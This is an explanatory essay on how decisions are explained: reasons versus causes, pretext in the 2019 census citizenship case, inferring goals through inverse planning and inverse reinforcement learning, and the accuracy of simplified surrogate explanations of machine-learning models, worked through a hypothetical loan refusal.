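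Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) inspired philosophers who wanted to explain actions without treating reasons as causes. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", asking for the agent's reason, applies to it. The answer often redescribes the action. For instance, A. I. Melden considered a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. "He is signalling" makes the movement intelligible by placing it in a familiar practice. Davidson replied that a driver could have a good reason to signal but raise his arm to wave to a friend. He is intentionally signalling only if he raised his arm in order to signal, and the redescription doesn't explain what makes that true.

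An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two ways of continuing this tradition. Some philosophers explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to him. Others appeal to the agent's purpose, which they don't think can be reduced to causal guidance by his reasons. They could say that the officer refused Ana in order to keep out a member of the family, rather than to follow the rule. A causalist would ask what could make this his purpose, other than that his wish to keep the family out caused the refusal.

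In *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action*, Margolis (1991) calls the theory untenable. *Reasons for Action* (2011) offers a "minimal and formal" account that tries to give the agent's own reasons their proper place. But the older encyclopedia entry describes the causal view as dominant, and I think Davidson's challenge is a good reason to prefer it.

Anscombe's followers are nevertheless right that a reason must be more than a cause. Warren Quinn imagined someone who turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and who sees nothing to be said for doing it. The disposition causes the action, but it isn't a reason for which he acts. Davidson agrees that the agent must see something to be said for the action. If an officer misreads a file because he is tired, his tiredness may accurately explain his refusal, but it isn't his reason for refusing.

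### Mixed motives

People often act for more than one reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone vacuums early in the morning because she won't have time later, and also because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Or she might have both reasons but act on only one. She may also know that the noise will disturb a considerate neighbour. If she gives this some weight but vacuums anyway, the concern guided her deliberation, but she didn't act for that reason.

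Suppose five officers all dislike Ana's family, and any of them would have refused her. They decide in different ways.

| Officer | How he decides | If she had another surname | If she had low card use | Reason he acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | refuses on the surname without reading further; applies the rule to everyone else | refuse | refuse | surname |
| Baker | applies the rule; considers the surname only if the file passes | refuse | refuse | history and card use |
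| Cole | considers both grounds and treats either as enough | refuse | refuse | both |
| Drew | considers both grounds and refuses only if he finds both | grant | grant | both |
| Ellis | applies the rule and is pleased with the result | refuse | grant | history and card use |

Abbott, Baker and Cole would agree about every possible applicant, so their decisions alone can't show which reason each acted on. An observer would need other evidence about how they decided.

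Dray holds that an accurate explanation must show that refusing Ana was the thing to do given the officer's beliefs and aims. Her history and card use meet this condition if he aims to follow the rule, and her surname meets it if he aims to keep the family out. Hempel would also require that the officer be rational, but that doesn't establish which aim he acted on.

Davidson requires each reason in the explanation to have caused the refusal in the right way. By this test, it is false that Abbott's reason was "her history and card use" or that Baker's or Ellis's was "her surname". Anscombe's followers could agree about all five officers, because they also require the explanation to give the consideration for which the officer acted. They would deny only that a consideration is the officer's reason because it caused the refusal.

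It is less clear what an explainer may leave out when the agent acted on two reasons. If Cole tells Ana that he refused her because of her history and card use, he gives a reason he acted on. But he would be lying if he said it was his only reason, and she may well assume that it was. The omission matters even more in Drew's case, because he would have granted the loan if her surname had been different. An explainer who mentions only one reason should say whether there were others.

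### The census citizenship question

The United States Supreme Court examined a cabinet secretary's stated reason for a decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. The only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits practices that dilute minority voting power. New York and other challengers sued.

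*The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census* (Schwartz and Hayes, 2019) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for two majorities. Four conservative justices joined him in holding that the Constitution and the Census Act permitted the question and that the evidence before Ross could support his decision. The four liberal justices joined him in holding that the decision was still unlawful because Ross had not given his actual reason. Ross's stated reason, better enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, would have been permissible, but the majority found that it was a *pretext*, a stated reason that conceals the real one.

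Roberts relied largely on the order of events. Ross began taking steps to add the question about a week after he took office, when there was "no hint" that he was considering the Voting Rights Act. In the rest of Roberts's account, which Howe quotes in *Opinion analysis*, Ross told his staff to make the question happen and waited while they explored whether another agency would request the data. He then personally asked the Attorney General whether the Department of Justice would make the request, and he adopted the voting-rights rationale late in the process.

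This is strong evidence because Ross's own department had worked hard to obtain the request. The request can't explain why he originally wanted the question, but it might still have been a cause of the final decision. If Ross thought he needed another agency's request to defend the question, he might not have added it without one. The request would then pass the but-for test, even if he didn't care about enforcing the Voting Rights Act.

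Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, dissented from the finding of pretext. He argued that courts should normally review the explanation an agency gave at the time, and shouldn't overturn its decision merely because it also had unstated reasons. In his view, the evidence did not establish that the stated reason "did not factor at all" into the decision. At most, it showed that leaders in both departments wanted the question for various reasons. He also warned that a judge who distrusted Ross could arrange the facts into an "eye-catching conspiracy web". Election Law Blog criticises that remark as a gratuitous attack on the trial judge.

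Justice Samuel Alito argued that the courts had no authority to decide whether the reasons Ross gave were his only reasons or his real ones. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by the other liberal justices, thought the decision would have been unlawful even without a pretext, because the evidence indicated that the question would make citizenship data less accurate. Unlike the finding of pretext, Breyer's objection was about whether the decision was justified and did not depend on why Ross made it.

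The majority accepted that an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons for a decision. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) quotes the majority's distinction between that typical case and this one, in which the sole stated reason seemed to be contrived. The majority asked whether the stated reason could adequately explain the decision, while Thomas asked whether the evidence showed that it had played no part.

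Thomas has a point, because the evidence about how the plan started doesn't rule out that Ross later came to care about voting-rights enforcement. But even if he did, giving that as his sole reason would have been misleading, since he had wanted to add the question from the start.

The majority sent the case back so that Ross could give his actual reason, which the majority did not have to establish itself. Ana could challenge the officer's letter in the same way. If the lender's records showed that he refused her before opening her credit file, she would know that his explanation was false, even if she never learned about the surname.

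## Inferring beliefs and goals from conduct

Nobody can observe another person's goals directly, so anyone who explains a decision by the decider's beliefs and goals has to infer them. The justices who found a pretext in the census case inferred it from what Secretary Ross did and when he did it. An auditor who suspects that the loan officer refused Ana because of her surname can read all of his decisions, but the lender's records don't list his motives.

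### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the usual method of inferring beliefs and goals the *intentional stance*. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If someone throws a brick at a man's head, we expect him to duck because we assume he sees it coming and doesn't want to be hit. Predicting this from the light reaching his eyes and the chemistry of his nerves would be impractical.

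As *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains, Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if assuming that it behaves rationally is a useful way to predict it. This seems too broad, since one can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have little in common. This excludes the thermostat but not the officer. If he refuses Ana, loses her cousin's paperwork and walks out of a party when her uncle arrives, his dislike of her family connects three events that look nothing alike.

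### Patterns in conduct and states in the head

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) asks when it is correct to attribute a belief or goal to an agent. Dennett starts with a grid of 900 dots that form five black bars, with some dots changed at random. One can describe the grid by listing every dot, or by saying "five black bars, except for these dots", which is shorter unless there are too many exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

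Dennett thinks that beliefs and goals are real because they capture a pattern that predicts what people do. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Anyone could predict its moves perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, but someone who realised that it was playing chess could usually predict them with far less effort by looking for good moves.

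In Dennett's account, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in someone's conduct comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain, partly obscured by slips and other errors. Dennett replies that order in conduct can also come from many small processes, none of which contains that order. He argues that beliefs would still affect what people do. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York can read it and come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to people affects the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters does.

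The disagreement matters most when two interpretations both work. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who both predict a woman named Ella well but attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Each treats his own mistakes as noise, and they may still disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that if neither can improve his interpretation by adjusting it, no deeper fact determines which beliefs she really has. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

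Engel (1995) objects in *Le patternalisme de Dennett* that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak to support realism about the mind, because Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs relate to physical states. The objection has some force when the aim is to explain a single decision. The same pattern predicts the decisions of both Abbott and the colleague who considers the surname only if a file passes the rule, but only Abbott refused Ana because of her surname.

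Dennett could reply that their wider conduct differs, since Abbott never looks at her credit entries. But that difference is evidence of how the refusal came about, which a realist wants an explanation to get right. If Davidson is right that a person's reason must cause his action, a pattern that predicts the officer's decisions isn't enough to explain this one. His dislike must have led to the refusal, though the explanation doesn't have to locate that dislike in a particular structure in his brain.

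### Inverse planning

Psychologists have turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Someone making a plan starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an observer runs this in reverse, starting with what someone did and working back to the goal. The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the situation as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, what each action leads to and what it costs.
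2. For each possible goal, work out how valuable each action would be to an agent with that goal. Assume that the agent usually, but not always, chooses the better action.
3. Give each goal a *prior*, its probability before the observer has seen the agent do anything.
4. Use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities in the light of what the agent did.

The second step uses the formula

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

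where ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a high β the agent almost always takes the best action. The fourth step is

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

and the result is the *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the observations.

The auditor could use it to compare two goals the officer might have: applying the lender's rule to everyone, or keeping Ana's family out. She gives the second a prior of 10 per cent. An action is worth 1 if it serves his goal and 0 if it doesn't. With β = 2, the probability that he takes the action that serves his goal is e² / (e² + 1), or about 88 per cent.

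The officer refuses Ana. Both goals favour this, so the auditor learns nothing. He then refuses Ana's cousin, who has a clean file. Wanting to keep the family out makes this refusal e² (about 7.4) times as likely as wanting to follow the rule does. The odds that he wants to keep the family out therefore rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:9. Another of Ana's cousins applies with a clean file, and he refuses her too. The table also shows the results for a less reliable officer with β = 0.5, who takes the action that serves his goal only 62 per cent of the time.

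| What the auditor has seen | Probability of the family goal, β = 2 | Probability of the family goal, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10% | 10% |
| he refuses Ana | 10% | 10% |
| he also refuses one cousin with a clean file | 45% | 15% |
| he also refuses a second | 86% | 23% |

The same three refusals make hostility to the family either very likely or rather unlikely, depending on how carefully the auditor thinks he chooses.

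She has also assumed that he read the cousins' files correctly. If he thought that both cousins had defaulted, refusing them was exactly what the rule required. The 2009 model leaves out mistakes of this kind by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extend the approach to infer beliefs and desires together, and Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, also infer what the agent has perceived. The calculation is the same, except that each hypothesis now combines a goal with a set of beliefs:

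P(beliefs, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goal) × P(beliefs, goal)

In one test of this approach, participants watched a character look for lunch in a scene with two parking lots, where up to three kinds of food truck might be parked. He can see a Korean truck in one lot but walks on to check the other. The walk makes sense if he prefers another food and doesn't know whether that truck is there. If he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to go. So a single action is evidence about both what he wants and what he believes.

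### How well the model predicts people's judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2009 paper reports three experiments in which participants watched a dot move through a simple maze. The experimenters told them the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw part of a path and rated how likely it was that the alien was heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 people saw more of the path and rated how likely it was that the alien had been heading for each place at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien travel to its goal several times and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

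The researchers compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal, and in the third, it may want to stop somewhere on the way. They also tested a simple rule of thumb that the alien is heading for whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation of each with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

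| | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest direction of movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one place. Their predictions differed when the latest moves could have led to either of two places, A or B, but the earlier path was more informative. In some mazes, for example, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to B. When the alien went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, whereas the rule of thumb predicts about equal ratings.

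No single assumption about goals worked best in all three experiments. People seem to have thought the alien changed its mind in the first two and made a planned stop in the third. They also seem to have assumed the alien was less reliable in the second experiment than in the first, since the value of β that best fitted their ratings fell from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest this may be because participants in the second experiment were told that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, or because the task was harder.

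These results are impressive as evidence of how people interpret conduct, at least in mazes, but they don't show that the interpretations are accurate. An animated dot has no goals to check an interpretation against, and the researchers measured the model's agreement with participants' judgements. If people share a mistaken assumption about how agents choose, a model with the same assumption will fit their judgements well.

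### Many goals fit the same conduct

Computer scientists study a similar problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the task is to recover an agent's *reward function* from its behaviour. A reward function specifies how good each state or action is for the agent. Ng and Russell (2000) show in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour, even if it always chooses perfectly.

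Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition that a reward function must meet to explain an agent's actions. In every state, the action the agent takes must lead to future states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition whatever the agent does, because every future is then worth nothing and the agent has no reason to act differently.

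Ng and Russell therefore add further preferences, such as choosing the reward function that scores the observed behaviour furthest above its alternatives. They also favour simple reward functions, which are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ramachandran and Amir instead calculate a probability for each reward function, much as the auditor does for the officer's two goals. All these methods need some assumption about how well the agent chooses.

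Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

Take an officer who always refuses Ana's family and applies the rule to everyone else. At least three accounts fit him.

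| | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | to keep the family out and apply the rule to everyone else | does what serves his wants best |
| Anti-rational | to lend to the family and break the rule with everyone else | does what serves his wants worst |
| Indifferent | nothing | follows fixed instructions |

The anti-rational officer has the reward function −R and a planner that always picks the worst option, so the two reversals cancel. The auditor would represent this by making β negative and reversing the value of every action, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If she made β negative without changing the values, his refusals of the two cousins would count as evidence against hostility. With β = −2, the probability that he wants to keep the family out would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

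For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. So conduct alone can't rule out any goal. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right account

Preferring the simplest account works well as a reason to reject perverse hypotheses, such as that the officer is anti-rational, when the observer already assumes that people are roughly rational. Someone who usually walks straight home but occasionally wanders a little probably just wants to get home. An observer could invent a separate errand for every detour, but if complicated goals have lower priors, that counts against this explanation under Bayes' rule.

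Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help in the same way when rationality is also unknown. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a rational agent with reward R into an anti-rational agent with reward −R takes only two minus signs, so the second description is hardly longer. The indifferent agent is even harder to exclude. Any account that fits the behaviour can be used to compute that behaviour, and a few more instructions give a planner that ignores rewards and always produces it. The indifferent account is therefore never much longer than the simplest account that fits.

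This argument depends on using a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language that gives the right account the shortest description, and that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But designing a language to favor the right account would require knowing which account was right.

They also suspect that the account most people would accept is more complex than the indifferent one, though they argue for this rather than prove it. A sensible account has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details, and people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Even if this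 suspicion is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to tell a person's wants from their exact opposites.

The result is also awkward for Dennett. The rational and anti-rational accounts predict the officer's decisions equally well and are about as short as each other, so both capture the pattern in those decisions. Dennett can reject the anti-rational account because the intentional stance treats people as rational from the start. But then the observer has assumed the officer's rationality rather than found it in his conduct. A realist can say that at most one account matches the states that produced his decisions. She would have to look beyond the decisions to find out which, if either, does, and even evidence about what goes on inside him might fit more than one description.

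### Charity and its limits

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree in their judgements of one another, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Philosophers have long defended one such assumption, the *principle of charity*, which is that we should interpret others as having mostly true and consistent beliefs and as acting mostly reasonably given those beliefs.

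Davidson saw charity as a condition of interpreting anyone, rather than as a kindness. Without it, an observer could keep any view of what someone wants by changing the beliefs attributed to that person. The auditor could insist that the officer adores Ana's family and thinks the button marked "refuse" grants the loan. Dennett gives a similar example, in which someone defends a failing interpretation by claiming that a woman with a gun mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Charity allows an observer to attribute such beliefs only with special evidence.

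Too much charity also leads to mistakes. Inverse planning allows for random errors, but people often make the same error repeatedly. The credit bureau in the town where Ana's cousins live might print its reports in an unusual layout, so that the officer sees a default in every report even though he is trying to follow the rule. An auditor who allows only for random slips will treat each refusal as further evidence of hostility, and after two cousins she will be 86 per cent sure that he is hostile when he isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about economists who infer preferences from choices, since failing to achieve something doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

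Observing the officer in more varied situations can expose this. If he grants loans to cousins from other towns, the layout becomes a better explanation than the surname. Similarly, someone who passes the same shop on the way home from the office, the doctor and a meeting across town probably means to go there, especially if the shop is far out of their way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that if an agent always chooses optimally, seeing its choices in a wide enough range of environments determines its reward function, except for changes of scale and added constants that don't affect its preferences.

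The auditor can submit two copies of a clean file that differ only in the surname, rather than wait for the right applicants. If the officer grants one loan and refuses the other, the surname made the difference. But the anti-rational officer would respond in the same way, so the auditor still needs to assume that the officer she is testing acts in line with what he wants.

She could also ask him, and his answer may help a great deal, since he can mention considerations she never thought of. But speaking is also conduct, and to learn from it she must assume that he understands the question and is trying to tell the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

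If the auditor makes reasonable assumptions and tests enough files, she can become confident that the officer wants to keep Ana's family out, but she still won't know why he refused Ana. Abbott and the colleague who applies the rule first would both refuse every cousin, though they refused Ana for different reasons. To tell which of them she is dealing with, the auditor needs to know what the officer looked at before he refused Ana.

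## How a simplified account can still be accurate

A full record of what an officer looked at and thought before he refused Ana would be too long for her to use, so any explanation she can use has to be simpler than what happened. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a complex machine learning model makes the decision, a simpler explanation of the model must be wrong.

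People often can't follow a large model's calculations, so they explain it with a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that every surrogate must misdescribe the original somewhere, because one that matched it completely would be the original, and nobody would need both. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a listener who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust the one she gets. Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand directly.

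The argument relies on three premises:

- An explanation of a model makes a claim about every case.
- A surrogate that matched the original in every case would be the original.
- Nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong about some cases.

The second premise is false if "matched" means only that the outputs agree. Suppose someone says that the lender gives 1 point for a short history, 1 for high card use and 2 for a recent default, and refuses anyone with 2 points or more. This account predicts the lender's decision for all eight files, but the lender never adds up points. Rudin makes a similar point about models that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Such a model may use age and criminal history but not race. Since all three are correlated, a surrogate could imitate the model well by using race, and would then wrongly suggest that the model predicts an arrest because the prisoner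 is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use. If "matched" means that the calculations are the same too, the premise is true, but almost by definition.

An explanation of a single decision can be simpler than the rule behind it and still be accurate. For example, a lender's refusal might be explained this way: "Your credit history was short, your card use was high, and this lender refuses everyone with both." This leaves out the part of the lender's rule about defaults, but everything it says is true, and it makes no claim about applicants with different credit records.

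The third premise depends on whether anyone knows where the surrogate's errors are. The surrogate "the lender refuses people with a recent default and nobody else" is wrong only about files like Ana's, and an explainer who knows this can avoid using it for her. With a large model, usually nobody has a list of the errors, so Rudin's distrust of surrogates is reasonable. But her argument doesn't show that every simple explanation is false.

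The argument does not distinguish between leaving something out and saying something false. An *abstraction* omits detail but still gives the right answers at its own level, while an *idealisation* includes something known to be false to simplify the account. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of London's Tube map, which leaves out a lot but also shows neat lines where the tunnels twist. The explanation of Ana's refusal that leaves out defaults is an abstraction, while the one that describes a points system is an idealisation if the explainer knows that the lender doesn't use points.

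Leaving things out can still ruin an explanation. Rudin describes an image that a network might label as a Siberian husky or as a transverse flute. The map of the parts of the image that count as evidence for one label looks almost the same as the map for the other. Even if each map correctly shows which parts the network used, it can't explain why the network chose one label over the other.

### Removing what made no difference

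The philosopher Michael Strevens has a procedure for deciding what an explanation can leave out. It starts with a true description of the causal process, detailed enough to entail the outcome. We then remove details one at a time, or replace them with more general statements, as long as the description still entails the outcome. When we can't go any further, the description contains only the factors that made a difference to the outcome.

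Suppose the lender counts a history under two years as short and card use over 50 per cent as high. Ana has a 14-month history and uses 83 per cent of her credit.

1. The full description says that a clerk named Ruth opened the file on Tuesday, read these figures, saw no default, followed the lender's instructions and refused.
2. The instructions would have led to a refusal on any day and with any clerk, so we remove Tuesday and Ruth.
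3. They would also have led to a refusal if Ana had defaulted, so we remove the absence of a default.
4. We replace "14 months" with "under two years" and "83 per cent" with "over 50 per cent".
5. If we remove either of these, the description no longer entails a refusal, so we stop.

This leaves the same two facts as Ana's abductive explanation, but the procedure can rule out one of Ben's two abductive explanations. If the clerk stopped reading at the default, Ben's card use didn't influence her, so it was never in the description and only the default can remain.

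The procedure needs a limit on generalisation. "Ana met at least one of the lender's conditions for refusal" also entails the refusal, and it is more general than the description in step 4. Strevens excludes such descriptions by requiring that all the cases a description covers produce the outcome through the same kind of process. This one fails because a refusal for a default and a refusal for history and card use go through different checks.

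### Useful falsehoods

The *ideal gas law* relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, quantity n and temperature T by the equation PV = nRT, where R is a constant. In the model behind it, molecules take up almost no space and never attract each other. Real molecules do attract each other, but this hardly affects the result at low pressure and high temperature. On Strevens's view, setting the attraction to zero is a way of telling other physicists that it makes no difference. The model is false only about details that his procedure would have removed.

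Other idealisations are false about things that do matter. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that haven't. Biologists explain this with a model in which pairs of bats meet repeatedly, and each does better in the long run by sharing with bats that share. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reports the philosopher Angela Potochnik's discussion of this model, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Biologists leave out population size and sexual reproduction because these also affect which traits spread, and including them would make the advantage of sharing harder to see. Potochnik and Catherine Elgin argue that such falsehoods can aid understanding even though removing them would mean giving up the model.

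On the *factive* view, only truths let us understand why something happens, and a false model helps only because some of its implications are true. Sullivan describes how physicists can replace the gas law with a more accurate equation that adds a series of terms for the interactions between molecules. In the right conditions these terms contribute almost nothing, so physicists can learn that the interactions hardly matter without pretending that there are none. A defender of the factive view could say that the bat model likewise correctly implies that the long-run benefits of sharing favour bats that share, even though there are other influences.

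Potochnik could reply that nobody would have noticed this without the false assumptions. She may be right, but that concerns how people come to understand something, and an explanation's accuracy depends on what the explainer claims. An explainer who uses the points system only to tell Ana which changes would get her the loan claims nothing false, but one who says that the lender adds up points is wrong.

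Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game: A Formal Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, use Strevens's distinction between understanding *with* a theory, which means being able to apply it, and understanding why something happens. A physicist can use Newton's theory to predict how billiard balls will move, but the theory is strictly false, so it doesn't give her a true understanding of why they move as they do. Ana could likewise learn to predict the lender's decisions perfectly with the points system and still be wrong about how the lender makes them.

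### Surrogates as idealised models

Critics say that surrogates give rationalisations rather than explanations. In Fleisher's version of the objection, a surrogate probably doesn't provide much understanding of the original model because it calculates something different and doesn't always give the same output. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because the gas law and the bat model also misdescribe how things work and make imperfect predictions, yet they still provide understanding.

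Fleisher's main example is LIME, a widely used method for explaining a model's individual decisions. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a loan application with a different salary or debt, and records the model's decision on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these decisions, giving more importance to copies closer to the actual case. The weights show which features mattered most. In one well-known test, LIME showed that a model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

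Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods have three benefits that are also signs of a scientific idealisation. They make the model simple enough to understand, they mark some features as unimportant by giving them no weight, and they draw attention to the causal patterns people care about. For example, LIME leaves out features that would matter only if they changed a lot, because an applicant is more likely to be able to make small changes.

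These signs aren't enough to show that a surrogate is a good idealisation. The rule that the lender refuses only people with a recent default is simple, gives no weight to history or card use, and focuses on one pattern, but it leaves out what mattered in Ana's case. Fleisher acknowledges that the signs can mislead and that a model also needs to predict well. He concedes that current methods often disagree, so successful uses may be rare. He also says that when a lender owes an applicant an explanation, the reason it gives must be what drove the decision. His defence of surrogates therefore doesn't lower the standard for the lender's letter to Ana.

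Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what methods like LIME are trying to do but not that they succeed. She proposes three ways to test whether they distort only what makes no difference:

- *Map*: the surrogate gives the same output as the original for every input.
- *Elimination*: in a given case, we can remove any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant without changing the original's decision.
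- *Prob*: one of the other tests succeeds with a probability above some threshold.

Popular methods fail the map test, since even the best one in a comparison that Sullivan cites agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination, but researchers have built models whose most important feature LIME and SHAP fail to show, which suggests that these methods would not reliably pass such a test. The prob test may be good enough for finding faults in a model, but not for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

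Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may have to pass both the map and elimination tests. The points system passes both because it gives the right output for every file and treats no entry as irrelevant, which leaves nothing to eliminate. But if Ben's clerk stopped at the default, the points system still wrongly implies that Ben's card use counted against him. Neither test can detect this error because both compare only inputs and outputs.

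### Explaining a model by what it believes

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* defends simplified explanations that take Dennett's intentional stance towards a model. It starts from how people explain their own decisions. A council that bans tall buildings could publish scans of its members' brains, but a more useful explanation is that it wants to protect nearby parks and believes the ban is necessary. Similarly, one could say that the image model believed that snow indicates a wolf. This shows that the model had a bad reason for its classification, even if nothing inside the model looks like that belief.

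Zerilli argues that a brief explanation that lets people predict what the decider will do is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified. He thinks surrogates can be misleading, but not because they are idealised. He admits that explaining a risk score by race would be somewhat misleading if the model used only age and criminal history. But he thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores well, because it would draw attention to a real correlation.

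The officers who dislike Ana's family are a problem for this view. Baker applies the rule first and considers the surname only if a file passes. He refused Ana because of her history and card use. The explanation "He believed Ana belonged to that family and wanted to keep them out" is brief and correctly predicts that he will refuse every member of the family, but it gives the wrong reason for Ana's case. Someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the refusal was unjustified.

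Zerilli thinks some decisions need a deeper explanation. One model found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. They probably recovered more often because doctors treated them more aggressively, not because asthma protected them. Knowing that the model "believed" asthma was a good sign would not be enough to judge its advice.

### Checking explanations for consistency

With most complex models, nobody has a correct explanation to compare a surrogate's with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose checking whether explanations are consistent instead. They want each method to give similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different ones. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases, each consisting of an input and the model's output, and X(z) is the explanation of case z, the first requirement is

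if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

where d′ and d measure how far apart the cases and the explanations are, and ε and δ are tolerances that depend on the context. Schuster and Boge call this *explanation method robustness*. *Explanatory robustness* adds that different methods with the same goal should agree about the same case, but not about cases that call for different explanations.

Existing methods for explaining a model's decisions often fail. In one study, several methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave very similar results for trained networks and for untrained ones with random settings, so those methods can't have been showing what the trained networks had learned. Schuster and Boge also cite studies in which two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, rarely agreed.

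Schuster and Boge regard their criteria as necessary for trusting an explanation but not sufficient, since several methods can agree and all be wrong. The first requirement, that similar cases with the same outcome get similar explanations, may not even be necessary. Suppose that the lender's files have a hundred entries and that Ana's and Ben's differ only in his default. The cases are very similar, and the lender refused both applicants. But if the clerk stopped reading at Ben's default, the accurate explanation of his refusal has nothing in common with the accurate explanation of hers. A method that got both right would fail the test unless δ, the allowed difference between explanations, were so large that almost any pair would pass. Schuster and Boge present no new experiments and leave open how often explanations that meet their criteria are correct.

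### Accuracy, simplicity and relevance

Watson and Floridi treat explanation as a game between Alice, who wants to understand a model's decision, and Bob, who helps her. Bob builds a simpler model, and Alice asks him what it would predict if various things were different. She goes on until she can answer such questions herself. The game scores an explanation in three ways:

- *Accuracy* is how closely Bob's model matches the original.
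- *Simplicity* is how well Alice learns to predict Bob's model.
- *Relevance* is how much Alice can expect to gain from the best action open to her, given what she now believes.

One explanation *Pareto-dominates* another if it is better in at least one of these ways and no worse in the others. The explanations that nothing dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, and Alice chooses among them according to what she needs. Watson and Floridi prove that the players will almost surely reach the frontier if Alice is rational, Bob's and Alice's models aren't too flexible, and the data determine the effect of each change she asks about.

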